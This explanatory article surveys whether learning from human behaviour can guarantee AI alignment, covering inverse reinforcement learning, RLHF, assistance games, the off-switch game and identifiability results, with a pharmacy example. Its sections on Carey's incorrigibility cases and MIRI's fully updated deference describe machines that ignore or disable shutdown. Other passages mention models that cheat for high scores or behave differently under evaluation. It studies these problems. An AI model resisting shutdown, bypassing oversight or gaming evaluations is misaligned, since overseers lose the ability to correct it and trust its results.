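# Can learning from human behaviour guarantee an aligned AI, and why is alignment so hard to prove?

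## What a guarantee would be, and how machines learn from people

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Nobody has managed to write down everything that people want, so much of the effort goes into value learning, which is any method by which a machine infers what people want from their actions, choices, corrections or words. It is unsettled whether such a machine can come with a guarantee, meaning a statement, derived from explicit assumptions, that a failure cannot happen or has at most a given probability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), lists as a central open problem whether anyone can guarantee mathematically that a model will not behave harmfully, or whether the probabilistic nature of these models rules that out.

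The demand for certainty is older than the field of AI alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener warned that when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it finishes, they need to be certain that the purpose they build into it "is the purpose which we really desire". His reasoning suggests that a roughly right purpose may be good enough for a machine that people can watch and stop in time.

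A machine might, for example, spend some months recording a pharmacist's work: the prescriptions that come in, the patients' records, the drugs and doses she hands over, and the times she refuses or phones the doctor. The machine then does the work without her. She would like to know beforehand that it will do the work as she and her patients would want.

### How a machine learns from a pharmacist

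Two terms describe what the machine might take away from those months. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation: for this prescription and this patient, dispense 20 tablets. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how desirable they are. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard mathematics that connects them. Write r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s. A policy is worth the expected value of

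r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the best policy is the one that makes this sum largest. The later terms matter in a pharmacy. Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a patient on blood thinners today and may cause a bleed next week.

To get from behaviour to reward, the machine also needs a human model, which is the assumption a learner makes about how people's values produce their behaviour, mistakes included. Late one afternoon the pharmacist picks up the wrong box. A learner that took her for infallible would have to conclude that she wanted the patient to have the wrong drug. A common human model, which Rawat and Rust trace through both economics and machine learning, instead makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible:

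log( P(a) / P(b) ) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Here Q(a) is the reward of action a plus the discounted value of what follows from it. If one action is worth 2 units more than another, she takes it about 7.4 times as often.

A human model can interpret other behaviour besides handing over a drug. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formalism covers demonstrations, comparisons between options, a push that moves a robot away and the decision to switch it off. In each case the person makes a choice, often without meaning to inform anyone, and the machine treats that choice as evidence about the reward. Most such models assume that the person is already good at the task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, dropped that assumption and studied a person who is still learning, such as a trainee in her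 first month. They proved that some methods of inference have guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

The simplest way to learn from the pharmacist is imitation. From records of situations and the actions she took in them, the machine learns a policy, which is a rule that predicts what she would do in each situation, much as other software learns to label photographs. This method doesn't assume that her actions were the best ones, and it copies her mistakes along with her skill. It works poorly for a drug she has never dispensed, because the records contain nothing to copy.

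Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same records but returns a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, introduced the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The machine searches for a scoring rule under which the pharmacist's conduct makes sense, perhaps one that penalises a dangerous interaction far more than a long queue. It then computes its own policy from that rule. It can score the new drug if it has information about what the drug does. However, many scoring rules usually fit the same records. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project, to their knowledge the largest published application, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The reward function had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations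 improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Language models usually learn human preferences by a third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the data are people's judgements of the machine's own output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps. Engineers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The process yields a reward model and a tuned language model whose policy the reward model has shaped. In the pharmacy, the machine would propose two ways to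 fill a prescription and the pharmacist would mark the better one.

This method also relies on a model of human behaviour, nearly the same as the one above. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice for fitting the scores, the log of the odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B equals the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 units higher, people should prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. In practice, feedback is noisy, subjective and different from person to person, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Lambert calls the resulting reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. Companies now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to the introduction to his lectures, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF,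 argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

### What "perfect alignment" can mean

People use "aligned AI" to mean different things. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, used it in a sense that does not include safety. The statement called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, partly because even with "perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control", according to a passage reproduced in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

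Alignment could mean that the machine has exactly our values, so that it ranks every outcome as we would. It could also mean that the machine always acts as we would want, or only that it never does anything catastrophic. In the pharmacy, a machine could easily meet one of these standards without meeting another.

Suppose the machine ranks outcomes exactly as the pharmacist does, with the patient's health first. A man comes in with a penicillin allergy that his record does not mention. The pharmacist would have asked him about allergies. The machine underestimates how often records omit them, so it hands over the penicillin. It does something nobody wanted because its beliefs are wrong, even though its values are right.

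Now suppose that the machine always acts as the pharmacist, the doctors and the patients would want. A new heart drug has passed its trials, everybody wants it, and identical machines dispense it in ten thousand shops. Five years later, the drug turns out to destroy the liver. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the system, while a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He concludes that people need to fix the target of alignment in advance, just as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. Otherwise anyone could relabel any bad outcome as misalignment after the fact.

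The independence also holds in the other direction. A machine that refers every prescription to the pharmacist will not poison anyone, but it is useless. Good conduct also does not require shared values. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A pure imitator does not rank outcomes at all, yet it might still fill every prescription correctly.

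Proving that a machine has inferred the right values would not show that it acts well, and someone who only wants to rule out catastrophe may not need it to infer those values at all. "What we want" also has to be defined before anyone can prove anything about it. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. If a doctor types 500 mg but means 50, for example, the instruction differs from the intention.

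### How strong an assurance can be

The strongest assurance is a proof that a given failure cannot happen. Engineers obtain such proofs by formal verification. They write a formal description of the system and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. They then prove, in steps a machine can check, that the system as described meets the specification.

A small program at the dispensing hatch shows all three. Let d be the dose that the learned policy proposes, and let m be the maximum single dose for that drug in the program's table, where every entry is zero or more. The description is that the program releases d if d ≤ m, and otherwise releases nothing and calls the pharmacist. The specification is that the released dose, x, never exceeds m. The proof has two cases. If d ≤ m, then x = d, so x ≤ m. If d > m, then x = 0, and x ≤ m because m is never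 negative.

The proof covers every possible prescription, and it holds however badly the machine learned from the pharmacist, because it doesn't depend on where d came from. But it shows only that each dose the program orders is within the maximum in its table. If someone typed the wrong maximum into the table, the program enforces the wrong maximum. If the motor drops two tablets when the program orders one, the patient gets double the dose even though the proof still holds. A customer who collects 1,000 mg of paracetamol five times in a day leaves with more than the usual adult daily limit of 4,000 mg, although each dose meets the specification. To prove something about the customer's health, an engineer would need a formal description of bodies, habits and other medicines.

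A weaker assurance is a proof that a failure has at most a stated probability. Suppose the pharmacist checks 3,000 of the machine's prescriptions and finds no error. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. She can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The claim assumes that errors on different prescriptions are independent and that future prescriptions come from the same mix as the ones she checked. Even if the claim is true, a shop that fills 200 prescriptions a day could still make a mistake about once every five days.

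Learning theory generalises this kind of argument as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Given enough examples from a fixed source, a learner's error on new examples from that source is probably small. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends the idea to alignment. Its learner faces a family of proxies for what people want, each with its own measure of error, source of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. In the pharmacy, one proxy might be correct labels and another the absence of dangerous interactions. The mathematical question is how many of these proxies the learner must see before it does well on the others. The paper acknowledges that any resulting guarantee depends on how the family represents the real objective, and on what connects the proxies the learner has seen to those it has not.

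Without defensible assumptions of that kind, testing gives confidence but no bound. If the pharmacist checked her 3,000 prescriptions in summer, they may not represent those she sees in winter, when feverish children need different doses. The problem is harder if the machine behaves differently when inspected. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a system can detect an evaluation and the evaluators see only a finite amount of its behaviour, that behaviour may not be enough to identify its objective. There is some evidence that models' knowledge of tests affects the results. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Tests remain useful for finding faults, since a single wrong dose disproves the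 claim that the machine never gives one.

### Five positions

Researchers disagree about which of these assurances to seek and what it should cover. Stuart Russell and others, whose approach *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes and criticises, hold that a machine can be provably safe if it starts out uncertain about people's values, learns about them through interaction and defers to correction. Their critics reply that behaviour does not determine values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains one reason, which is that a reward function that scores everything equally makes every behaviour optimal. Others argue that one misaligned act by a powerful enough system could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal that Großmann discusses, would instead prove safety against a written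 specification, using a world model (a formal description of how the system's actions change its surroundings) and a verifier. Still others think the right aim is to bound the risk, and ask for good evidence that serious failures are rare enough in a particular use.

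## The case that a machine uncertain of our values can be provably beneficial

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames the problem of control on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside settings like chess. A capable machine with a fixed objective will also take steps in advance to ensure it achieves that objective, including steps against anyone who might interfere.

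In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes a different kind of machine. Its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. If the machine turns out to have misunderstood, nobody has to rewrite its aim, because only its estimate of what people want needs to change.

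The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more. If it could never get further evidence about what a pharmacist wants, it might as well average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. If it can get more evidence, fixing the objective this way is a mistake, because asking or waiting may be worth more than acting on its best guess.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a mathematical game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws a state of the world and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although both know the probabilities of its possible values. In each round both players see the state s, the human takes an action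 h, the robot takes an action m, and the world moves to a new state. The two players are trying to maximise the expected value of the same sum:

r(s₀, h₀, m₀; θ) + β r(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + β² r(s₂, h₂, m₂; θ) + …

As before, β discounts later rewards. The robot's reward is the human's reward, but this doesn't mean the robot has the human's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

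Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she may do better by teaching the robot what she values. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes any mix of two paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot starts out considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.51 and she acts as if nobody were watching, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is somewhere above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

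The shared reward gives the pharmacist a reason to teach the robot without being instructed to. It also gives the robot a reason to ask questions, which is the first property of optimal solutions listed in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017). If a dispensing machine doesn't know which of two hay fever tablets the pharmacist would give a lorry driver, it can ask her in a few seconds, and a wrong guess may do much more harm than that short delay.

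### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the same reasoning could make a machine accept being stopped. In the game, a robot has thought of an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

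In the pharmacy, the action might be to replace a patient's usual tablets with a cheaper brand. On the machine's evidence so far, there is a probability of 0.9 that the pharmacist would value the swap at +10 and a probability of 0.1 that she would value it at −20. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

If it defers to a pharmacist who never errs, she allows the good swap and blocks the bad one:

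0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Deferring is therefore worth 2 more than acting, which is the expected harm that she prevents. Now let her give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of swap it is. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 8.45 and the machine waits for her. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 5.7, and a machine acting in her interest goes ahead without asking.

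The incentive to defer also shrinks as the machine grows more certain. With the same payoffs, if p is the probability that the swap is bad, deferring is better than acting when e is below 2p/(1 + p).

| Probability that the swap is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate below which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
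| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes.

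Their fallible human follows the common human model described earlier, so she errs most often when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate. The log odds that she allows an action worth U are U/b, where a larger b means noisier judgement. At b = 5 she wrongly blocks our good swap 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 2 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth about 7.9 and the machine waits for her decision. At b = 10 those rates rise to 27 and 12 per cent, deferring is worth about 6.3, and the machine acts alone.

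For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they also derived a formula for how much better deferring is than the best alternative:

incentive to defer = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a stronger incentive to defer to her when it is uncertain and her judgement is good, and a weaker one when it is confident that the action is good or that it is bad.

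A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. Designers also can't just make the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then get little done, though an overconfident machine is hard to correct. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

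### What the theorem assumes

The result about a rational human depends on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- The machine really does aim to maximise the human's utility. The theorem says nothing about how to build a machine with that aim.
- The human has a utility function, knows what the proposed action is worth to her, and decides accordingly.
- The machine's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, allows for the action being bad. For deference to serve her well, those probabilities must also be roughly right.
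- The machine treats her decision as evidence about the action. If it modelled the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of acting and shutting down.
- Waiting costs nothing, and her decision is the only further evidence the machine can get.
- There is one human and one decision.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot information about her preferences. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. The model still assumes that both players know the same prior, which the paper calls unlikely in real applications.

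Serving several people creates a different difficulty. A doctor, a patient and an insurer may want different drugs dispensed, and each might exaggerate to get their way. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply here. They explored whether people would mislead the robot less if doing so left them with a worse option during the demonstration itself. Russell's list of open problems includes how to weigh different people's interests, and how to deal with preferences that change over time or that a machine might change to make them easier to satisfy.

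### When the machine's starting assumptions are wrong

Russell's central claim is also conditional. He writes that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives nonzero probability, and bias is a systematic tilt in those probabilities.

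In the pharmacy example, a biased prior can make the machine act when it should defer. Suppose the true probability of a bad swap is 0.1, but the machine's prior puts it at 0.001, and the pharmacist errs 1 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that her errors would lose more value than her oversight would save, so it acts at once. Under the true probability, acting has an expected value of 7, while deferring would have had one of 8.89.

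Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built cases in which the machine ignores a stop order. In a pharmacy version of his main example, the machine can give a mild drug worth 1 or a strong drug worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the pharmacist knows which. The strong drug is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the machine scores the strong drug at 2 or 54.

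The faulty machine always chooses the strong drug. If the pharmacist orders it to shut down, the order can only shift its belief between θ = 0 and θ = 1. On either value, it scores carrying on above shutting down, which is worth 0, so it carries on. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the pharmacist loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other cases bring at most 2 each, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever orders she gives. Carey adds that a wrong prior can produce the same behaviour with trivial changes to the example.

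He then tried to repair the machine. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the pharmacist can ask for the mild drug and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes the correctly built machine shut down too, so it does no useful work. Another repair makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would expect from continuing. That works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

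None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, because Carey's machines violate its assumptions. But people want an off switch largely in case the programmers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes they haven't. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, like the dose check at the dispensing hatch, inside a machine that has no incentive to disable it. He thinks such a system could be described within the framework of assistance games.

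A machine can also resist correction when its code is right and the true goal is among its hypotheses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes that the person plays as if alone. At one point, a person who wants shape A has one good move, to the side, while a person who wants shape B can equally well go to the side or up. A sideways move is therefore twice as likely from someone who wants A. If the robot gave A a probability of q beforehand, Bayes' rule raises it to

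2q / (1 + q).

If q is 0.3, the result is 0.46, and the robot still builds B. An upward move would have strengthened its mistaken belief. If q starts below one third, no move by the person will stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chooses moves knowing the robot will interpret them. It therefore takes the sideways move as a deliberate sign of A. For a restricted class of games, they prove that one round of this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step and gives the best possible pair of strategies. Earlier researchers had worried that such robots might cope worse with people who are not trying to teach, which is one way a robot's model of people can be wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate.

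### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn more only by letting the human decide. A real machine could read the pharmacist's old records instead. With that option in our example, the machine can disable its switch, study the records until it knows whether she would want the swap, and then do the right thing. If studying the records reduces the payoff by c, this plan is worth 9 − c, compared with 9 − 11e for deferring. With a pharmacist who errs 5 per cent of the time, the machine bypasses her whenever c is below 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information might give a robot an incentive to disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

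*Fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends this point into a general objection. It describes a machine that gives equal probability to three accounts of what people want and expects people to pursue the right one fairly well. If the machine had to choose now, it might do best to let people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves. But it would do better to stay on, learn from watching them which account is right, and then pursue that account more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer, and a machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown today.

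If one of the three accounts is correct, people may be happy with the outcome. But if none is, the machine settles on the best of its wrong hypotheses, or an average of them, and treats people's protests as something it has already considered. The article concludes that a sufficiently advanced machine with this kind of uncertainty is about as hard to correct as one with a fixed objective.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reproduces an exchange in which Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the argument. Russell replied that the machine in the argument is certain of something badly wrong, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. He added that if the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that secures them 99.9 per cent of the value, people would probably still do far better than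 by their own efforts. Continuing to observe is also an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine has reason to ask permission for that too.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops deferring well before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain. He also doubted that anyone can yet write a rule for learning human values that would arrive at even roughly the right ones. If somebody did find such a rule, people would never need to stop the machine, but they still could not stop it if they had made a mistake in the rule.

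The blog's author concluded that the two men disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. In giving his figure of 99.9 per cent, Russell assumes that a small error in the machine's values leads to a small loss. But a machine that shared nearly all of the pharmacist's values and lacked only her concern for unborn children could do terrible harm to pregnant patients. Giving every possible utility function some probability would help, but Carey notes that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. Even including the right utility function in the prior would not be enough if human behaviour could not distinguish it from the others, which is the worry behind the no-free-lunch theorem for value learning.

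### Assistance games at scale

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine with current methods. Critics say that deep learning, which adjusts a neural network until it scores well, has no natural place for uncertainty about the goal. Russell replied that this objection applies only to systems built with deep learning alone, and that future systems may combine it with methods that are easier to program.

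Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) have since built a combination of that kind in *AssistanceZero*. They used the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier experiments had mostly involved about ten possible goals in small grid worlds. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

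A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero works out the goal separately from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, then uses both predictions to compare possible moves. On houses that were not in its training data, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the structure and cut the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

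Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but much weaker evidence for the safety guarantee. The theorems concern exact solutions to the game, and the network only approximates one. The researchers could also write down every possible goal as a grid of blocks and score it exactly, which nobody can do for a patient's health. The assistant also had to train with a simulated person. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of simulating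 them. Models that only maximised reward predicted real players poorly, and the best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, the two would exchange messages, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, since fooling the user would not fool the judge. But its reward would depend on the judge's verdict, so if the judge misunderstood the task, the goal the assistant learned would include that mistake.

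## The case that behaviour does not determine values

An assistance game works out well for people only if their behaviour eventually shows the machine what they want. Critics doubt that it will, however long the machine watches. They question whether values are identifiable from behaviour. Something is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out one answer. If two accounts of a pharmacist's values predict exactly the same conduct, ten more years of records will not help a machine choose between them.

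### A perfectly rational person

Suppose the pharmacist never makes a mistake and the machine knows it. Many reward functions still fit her behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised all of them in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh restate the theorem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If rewards depend only on the situation a person is in, a reward function makes her policy optimal exactly when, in every situation and for every action a,

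expected value of the next situation under her policy ≥ expected value of the next situation after a.

The value of a situation here is the total discounted reward she would collect from then on by following her policy. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so her behaviour narrows the candidate reward functions to a region, which usually contains more than one serious candidate. The region always includes the reward function that assigns the same reward to everything, because it makes the two sides of every comparison equal.

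Amin and Singh treat some of the ambiguity as harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, changes only the scale on which rewards are measured. The ambiguity is more serious when a creature in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Watching it in that maze can't show whether it values only x, or also values square y a little and passes through y when y lies on a shortest path to x.

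There is also a recipe for producing rival reward functions in bulk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who called it potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + β Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

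Along any sequence of states, the changes add up to

−Φ(s₀) + βΦ(s₁) − βΦ(s₁) + β²Φ(s₂) − β²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything after the first term cancels. The total changes by the same amount whatever the person does, so the best policy stays the best.

An example with two states shows how different the rivals can be. A pharmacy shelf is either full or empty. If the pharmacist places an order today, the shelf is full tomorrow. Otherwise, it is empty. A day with a full shelf is worth 3 to her, and placing an order is worth −1. Let β be 0.5, and let Φ be 3 for a full shelf and 0 for an empty one.

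| Shelf today | Action | Shelf tomorrow | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Order | Full | 2 | 1.5 − 3 | 0.5 |
| Full | No order | Empty | 3 | 0 − 3 | 0 |
| Empty | Order | Full | −1 | 1.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty | No order | Empty | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, an order gives her a reward of −1 today and 3 tomorrow. The 3 is worth 1.5 today, so she orders every day. With the new rewards, she still orders every day, but because she gets 0.5 from the act of ordering, and she doesn't care about the shelf.

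Her mistakes would not show which reward function she has either. In the common human model described earlier, the log odds that she orders are 0.5 under both reward functions, so either pharmacist would order on about 62 per cent of days. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, in general, the behaviour of people who follow that model does not determine their reward function. For any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, and behaviour fixes only n × (k − 1) of them. In the shelf example, that leaves two of the four numbers free. Cao et al. describe the difficulty as distinguishing an act's immediate reward from the later rewards a person expects from it.

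### A person of unknown rationality

People make mistakes, many of them systematic. A machine that learns from the pharmacist's behaviour has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the two cannot be separated from behaviour alone.

They call the link between wants and acts a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner-reward pair (p, R) fits someone with policy π if

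p(R) = π.

Their machine already knows π perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π, and call this a no-free-lunch theorem after similar results about search and optimisation. For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Everything the pharmacist does is therefore compatible with any values at all.

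Suppose someone checks every prescription for dangerous interactions from Monday to Thursday but skips the check on Fridays. At least five explanations fit this behaviour perfectly, and they call for very different kinds of help.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe patients | Well, except when she is tired on Fridays | Check every day |
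| Checks from Monday to Thursday and none on Friday | Perfectly | Check from Monday to Thursday |
| A check on Friday and none on other days | By always doing the opposite | Check only on Fridays |
| Nothing | From fixed habit | Anything |
| Harmed patients | Against her own wishes, except when she is tired on Fridays | Never check |

The machine can't make itself safe by hedging. Any policy it follows falls short of the best possible result under R by some amount, and under the reversed function −R by another. The two shortfalls add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. A machine with no assumptions about human rationality therefore always risks at least half of the greatest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

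Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, surprisingly, that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

For any pair that fits the pharmacist, a short program that applies p to R reproduces her policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. A few extra lines turn that program into a perfectly rational pharmacist, by scoring whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0, then choosing the action with the highest score. Putting a minus sign in both the reward and the planner gives a pharmacist who wants the reverse and always does the opposite of what she wants. A planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy gives the pharmacist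 who wants nothing. All three pairs are about as short as any pair that fits her can be.

The sensible account, in which she wants safe patients and gets tired, is probably longer because it has to contain information that her policy doesn't, such as how much of the skipped check comes from fatigue and how much from a wish to go home. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the exact size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

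They offer this last step as a conjecture. The rest depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They therefore assume a reasonable language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little space. The most disturbing result doesn't need the conjecture, because the explanation that the pharmacist wants patients harmed differs by only two minus signs from the explanation that she wants them safe. The two are therefore about equally simple, however long they are.

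In a note introducing a shorter version of the argument by Armstrong, Rohin Shah writes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning engineers use to favour simple models, though he still considers the proof suggestive.

Looking inside the person's head would not settle what they value. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program we know. It presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button instead. The program is the same whether the switch overrode what the agent wanted, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys.

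### Values that people have not yet formed

We have assumed so far that the pharmacist has a reward function for the machine to find, but sometimes a person is still working out what she values.

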